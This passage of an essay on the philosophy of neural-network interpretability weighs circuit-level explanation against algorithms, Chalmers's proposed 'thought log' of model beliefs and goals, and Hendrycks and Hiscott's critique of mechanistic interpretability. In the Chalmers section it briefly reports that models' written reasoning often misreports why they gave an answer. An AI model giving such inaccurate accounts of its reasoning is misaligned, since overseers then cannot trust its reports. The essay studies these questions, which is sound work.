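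Russin and colleagues compare two ways to give a learner a head start. One is to build in symbols that are guaranteed to combine. The other is to build in a looser division of labour, such as separate pathways for structure and content, and let the network learn its own representations. The first gives a better guarantee, but the second leaves more room to learn from data. The two approaches also predict different mistakes. A learner that depends on the division between structure and content should handle new combinations of familiar structures and contents, but have trouble with a completely new structure. Lake and Baroni's network showed this pattern on the standard benchmarks even though its architecture had no such division, so we can't tell from the pattern alone where a network's structure comes from.

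How a network acquired its structure is a different question from how it realises that structure. To explain why a calculator adds, we have to mention the people who designed it, because an account of its transistors doesn't tell us. Training explains a network's structure in the same way that design explains a calculator's, so a theory of training isn't a theory of implementation.

A classicist could say that such a theory would explain how networks acquire a classical architecture, and that the classical theory would still be the right account of how they think. That would be correct if the architecture they acquired were classical, but the mechanisms researchers have found for binding names to foods are only partly classical.

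### When the algorithm is only nearly right

Those mechanisms make errors that a symbolic lookup would not. Smolensky's (1988) general argument about such cases is that we can ignore everything below the highest level at which an exact description is possible. For example, a game-playing program may have one part that generates moves and another that evaluates them. A lower-level program carries out both exactly by manipulating lists, so anyone who wants to predict the moves can ignore the lists.

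For a symbolic program, that level is the one where we talk about moves, sentences or other things the task is about. Smolensky thought that for a connectionist network it is lower, at the level of units and their activity:

| Description of the system | Symbolic program | Connectionist network |
|---|---|---|
| In concepts, when it consciously applies rules | exact | good approximation |
| In concepts, when it works by intuition | exact | rough approximation |
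| In units and their activity | unnecessary for prediction | exact |

He therefore denied that a symbolic description relates to a network as a program relates to its compiled code. He compared the relation to the one between classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws describe planets and billiard balls very well, but only approximately, and quantum mechanics is needed to say where they fail and to explain why they work as well as they do.

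Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists of names and foods fit this comparison. The rule "look up Pete and return what he loves" predicts most of a model's answers when the list is short, but to explain its errors in longer lists, we need to consider how its vectors represent position.

But Smolensky's principle is about prediction, not explanation. We explain a planet's orbit with Newton's laws rather than quantum mechanics, even though Newton's laws are strictly false. Similarly, an algorithm that accounts for 98 of a network's 100 answers may be the best explanation of those 98.

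We also don't need to go down to the level of the weights to explain an error that the algorithm can't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula for the models' answers has no terms for neurons. It is more detailed than the lookup rule but far less detailed than the trace.

The approximation is better in some networks than in others. If researchers have established as good a fit as in the hierarchical equality experiment, and we want to know only why the network gives the answers it does, "mere implementation" fairly describes the rest. Researchers have seldom found such a fit in language models outside narrow tasks.

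### Why do all the models have it?

Suppose researchers examine a hundred language models and find induction heads in every one. They can now explain how each model continues a repeated sequence, but not why all the models have these heads, and diagramming the same circuit in more models would not help them explain it.

This part of the charge still holds, because a circuit doesn't explain why it recurs, just as Goodale and Mascarenhas's list of four sentences doesn't explain why the list is complete. Of the four differences from 1988, only the role of training helps here, because the question is no longer about one artefact.

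The charge in this form doesn't favour the algorithm over the circuit. "All hundred models run the induction rule" is a better summary than a hundred diagrams because it leaves out the differences between the models, but it doesn't explain why they all run that rule. In the four-sentence language, a grammar explains why a speaker who has three of the sentences also has the fourth, but not why every speaker has the grammar. A circuit with shared parts can give the same kind of explanation. If one head copies the previous token whatever it is, that explains why a model that can continue "cat sat" can also continue a pair of random tokens.

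Some studies of multiple networks show only what recurs, not why. Nanda and colleagues found waves in all five of their addition networks. But Sun and Toneva's comparison suggests that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different algorithms to identify who received a drink, and only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles. Researchers should therefore check that all models have a circuit before asking why they do.

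Other studies test whether the structure still appears under different conditions. Induction heads need at least two attention layers, and they formed at a different time when Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. Li and Webb varied the data. In 2022 work cited by Russin and colleagues, Stephanie Chan and others found that whether a network learns to use examples in its input depends on both its architecture and the statistics of its training data. These results support claims such as "if the data had been less varied, the network would not have had this mechanism", the kind Woodward thinks explanations should support.

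The most informative studies derive the structure from how training works. He, Wang and colleagues' account of how one wave crowds out the others would explain why every neuron ends up with a single frequency. It would also explain why two copies of a network end up with different frequencies, since their random starting weights differ. An account that explains both is better than one that explains only what the copies share. But it remains unclear why there are waves at all.

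Nobody has a derivation like this for large language models, and the experiments that vary data or architecture mostly use small networks. Even a complete theory of training might show only that a mechanism is very likely to develop. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted more, since they thought minds with gaps could not occur. But it's unclear why a network's training should have to meet a higher standard than a child's development, which also sometimes goes wrong. If 99 of 100 training runs produced induction heads, and researchers could say what was unusual about the other run, they would have explained why models have those heads.

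### Beliefs and goals

Some people have a different reason for thinking the best explanations lie above the level of circuits. Chalmers returned to networks in 2025 and argued that people who want to understand AI systems need to know what the systems believe and want. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because they are attitudes (such as believing or wanting) towards a proposition (such as "it is hot outside").

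Knowing which concepts are active in a model doesn't establish which proposition it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even once the proposition is known, it matters a great deal whether the model has it as a goal or merely supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers also thinks a sparse autoencoder could not possibly have a separate latent for every proposition, so his programme needs an account of binding, that is, of how models combine concepts.

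His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. He uses "belief" and "goal" loosely enough to apply to a thermostat, to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds.

Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better, but he thinks it may be too hard for people to follow, may not explain why the system acted, and may miss generalisations. Difficulty and missed generalisations are serious problems for the trace but much less so for a good circuit account. The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is easy to follow and covers more than one question. The objection about reasons is the strongest of the three. A circuit diagram for the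 chess program could show how each number affects the next without showing that the program moved its queen in order to win.

Chalmers holds that most things have several good explanations, so his view isn't the "mere implementation" charge. The lower level would also be difficult to do without, because much of the best evidence for attitudes comes from it. In the work on Othello, a classifier could detect from a network's activations whether there was a black piece on a given square. The evidence became much stronger when researchers changed the activations to those for a white piece and the network's moves then suited a white piece. Models' written reasoning would be a more convenient source, but Chalmers notes that it often misreports why they gave an answer.

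Attitudes are also approximations. After researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it may advise a tourist to fly to Rome to see it. But Chalmers reports that when given the opening "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't supply the name. A log that recorded the belief "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would fit the model's advice to the tourist but not its failure to complete the sentence. Explaining that failure requires knowing that the edit changed what the model retrieves when it reads "Eiffel Tower" but not what it retrieves when it reads "Rome".

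Some readers of the paper have raised a related objection. Chalmers says that anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q", for every q. One network might store "Paris is in France or the Moon is made of cheese" as a separate fact, while another stores only "Paris is in France" and works out the longer sentence when asked. They seem to have the same belief, but if an experimenter removes the fact about Paris, only the second will stop accepting the longer sentence. Chalmers could restrict the log to thoughts active at the time. He also suggests recording the mechanism behind each attitude, which brings circuits back into the log.

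### Weather without molecules

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more critical of circuit research. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, they argue that neural networks are complex systems and that people understand such systems from the top down, as meteorologists understand the weather without tracing every molecule in the air. They want researchers to work with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which they say has made models more honest and harder to attack.

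One of their arguments is that nobody would have needed such a large model if a short explanation of it were possible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago.

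This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of one thing it does. A national telephone directory is enormous, but one sentence can explain how to find a number in it. A language model could likewise store a vast number of facts and have only a few ways of looking them up. Hinton may well be right about pedestrians, in which case researchers can hope for no more than a collection of partial rules.

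Short explanations also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This objection applies at least as much to representation engineering, where a single direction may stand for all of "honesty". If unusual cases matter most, Smolensky's argument suggests studying networks at a lower level rather than a higher one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers. They conclude that the organisation of components reveals more than single components do. Circuit researchers could agree, since a circuit describes how components are organised. They don't trace every number in a model either, and a feature is usually a pattern across many neurons. Both sides would consider the direction that controls refusal a respectable result. They therefore disagree less than the comparison with molecules suggests, and mainly about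 whether to go on to study the parts that produce and use such directions.

Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the field's record, including saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a network. A 2020 study found that one such method gave nearly the same maps after parts of the network were set to random values. This was a serious failure, but according to Chalmers, researchers first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on circuits partly to distinguish it from saliency maps. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss induction heads or modular addition.

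Two of their other examples are harder to dismiss. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after finding them worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

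The first result suggests that the account was incomplete, and it fits the pattern of explanations that fail on new cases. The second is about detection, which is a different task from explanation. A simple classifier can be very good at detecting harmful intent without showing what the model does about it. That may be enough for someone who only wants to block harmful messages. But if a model detects the intent and still helps the user, neither the classifier nor a direction that usually makes the model refuse can explain why. Someone would have to find out what the later layers did with the information.
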